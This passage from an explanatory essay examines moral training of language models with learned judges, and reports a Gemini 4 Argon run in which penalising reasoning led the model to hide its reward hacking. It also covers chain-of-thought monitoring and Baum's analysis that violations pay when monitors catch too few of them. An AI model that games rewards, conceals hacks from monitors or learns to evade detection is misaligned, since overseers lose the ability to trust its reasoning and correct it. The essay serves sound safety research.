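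The utilitarian scores of 0.964 and 0.014 also imply that τ is below about 0.24, because two shares can't differ by more than 1. If An and Du used the same τ throughout, the model trained on deontology agreed with deontological labels at most about 22 percentage points more often than with utilitarian ones. That is a real shift, but much smaller than the scores of 0.657 and 0.265 suggest. An and Du also reported the best score each model reached during training, measured on the same 50 dilemmas. The deontological score peaked halfway through and then declined, so training to the end would have produced a worse model.

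The model trained on deontology learned more than a preference for one answer position. The first option matches the deontological label in about 75% of dilemmas in the dataset and the virtue label in about 72%. A model that always chose the first option would do almost equally well on both sets of labels, but this model's virtue score fell to 0.079.

An and Du suggest that virtue training failed because the model already favoured virtue ethics, but a score of 0.586 leaves plenty of room for improvement. The training method may also have contributed. If a model often gives four answers that all match the virtue label, they all get the same decision reward, and only the keywords influence what it learns.

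### What agreement with a label shows

A model that matches the utilitarian labels has learned to agree with Claude Sonnet 4's reading of utilitarianism, but other readings are possible. For example, a utilitarian could argue that the wounded soldier should be spared because armies that kill the wounded encourage their enemies to do the same.

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that this difficulty affects every rule because, following Wittgenstein, no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. They cite a case from Plato in which a man borrows a knife from a friend, who later demands it back in a rage, wanting to kill someone. The rule "always pay one's debts" seems to require returning the knife, and the man needs values from outside the rule to recognise that this would be wrong. A learned judge can be seen as an attempt to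 supply those values through examples, but the examples only show how somebody applied the rule in the past, and a trained agent may reach situations that none of them resemble.

A label also records a decision that has no consequences, since the model loses no points by sparing the soldier and nobody lives or dies as a result. In MoralSim, by contrast, language models cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game for them. Agreement with a label is therefore good evidence of what a model will recommend, but weaker evidence of what it will do when the recommended action lowers its own payoff.

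Rewarding the explanation can widen this gap. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* suggests that a reward from a language model judge may teach a small model to use moral language without behaving morally. In that study, nobody had checked the reward against human moral judgments.

### A penalty that silenced the reasoning

Google observed a similar gap between what a model writes and what it does in training for ordinary tasks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking (such as passing a task's checks without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives the details. The run was small and did not produce a released model.

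Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model hacked 100 times in a fixed number of tasks at the start of the run, and that the 26% increase is a fair measure of how much hacking grew. It mentioned about 89 of those hacks and left out about 11. By the end, it hacked 126 times in the same number of tasks, mentioning about 80 hacks and leaving out about 46. Unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, even though it was hacking more.

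Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run, but the mechanism is easy to understand. A model loses reward if it gives up a shortcut, but not if it just stops mentioning it. A moral judge that penalises selfish-sounding reasoning would create the same incentive to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour.

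The lost words were also useful for monitoring. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers used one language model to look for reward hacking by another in coding tasks. The monitor caught much more when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. Dragan and Popa use the accident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

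Leaving the reasoning alone does not remove the incentive to break rules. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. In the simplest case, a violation gains *g* points, the monitor catches it with probability *q*, and the penalty is *L*. The violation pays whenever

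$$g > qL$$

With a gain of 5 and a penalty of 20, the agent does better by breaking the rule if the monitor catches fewer than 25% of violations. An agent that is caught 40% of the time at first has reason to obey. More training can make it less safe, because if it learns to avoid detection and the rate falls to 20%, it does better by breaking the rule even though the reward hasn't changed.

Baum argues that the same incentives can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. If a convenient argument leads to a violation that earns reward, training reinforces the argument along with the action.

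### Checking the judge and rewarding the deed

Checking learned judges against people's judgments could make them more accurate. Sagar proposes having people correct the labels, and An and Du suggest building human feedback into the rewards and the definitions of the frameworks. People can agree well on clear cases. Two Jiminy Cricket annotators who independently labelled 42 events always agreed on the broad category and agreed on the severity 95% of the time.

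An average rate of agreement is not enough, though, because a trained agent doesn't encounter a judge's mistakes at random. Only 31 of Sagar's 767 labels were for care, yet a few mistaken care labels in a single game produced almost all the apparent virtue, and a random sample would contain very few of them. A better check would be to examine what the agent does after training, especially where its moral score has risen most, and to repeat this after every correction. Baum accepts that better monitors can help but describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game that a sufficiently capable agent might need to win only once.

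The other remedy is to tie the reward to actions, as in the moral training on the prisoner's dilemma. An agent can't earn such a reward by producing moral-sounding text, and its reasoning remains available as evidence. An and Du move toward this by giving the decision a larger reward, but the decision is still only a line of text. A stronger test would put the trained model in a task where the same choice has consequences and the wrong option earns more points.

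Rewarding actions works best where someone can establish what happened. The Jiminy Cricket annotations do this because they are attached to events in the source code, so the agent's description of an event makes no difference. For an agent that sends emails or edits files, a person or another model must still decide whether an action was a theft, a favour or a mistake. The designer then needs a learned judge again, but this judge can examine records of what the agent did instead of the agent's account of why it did it.
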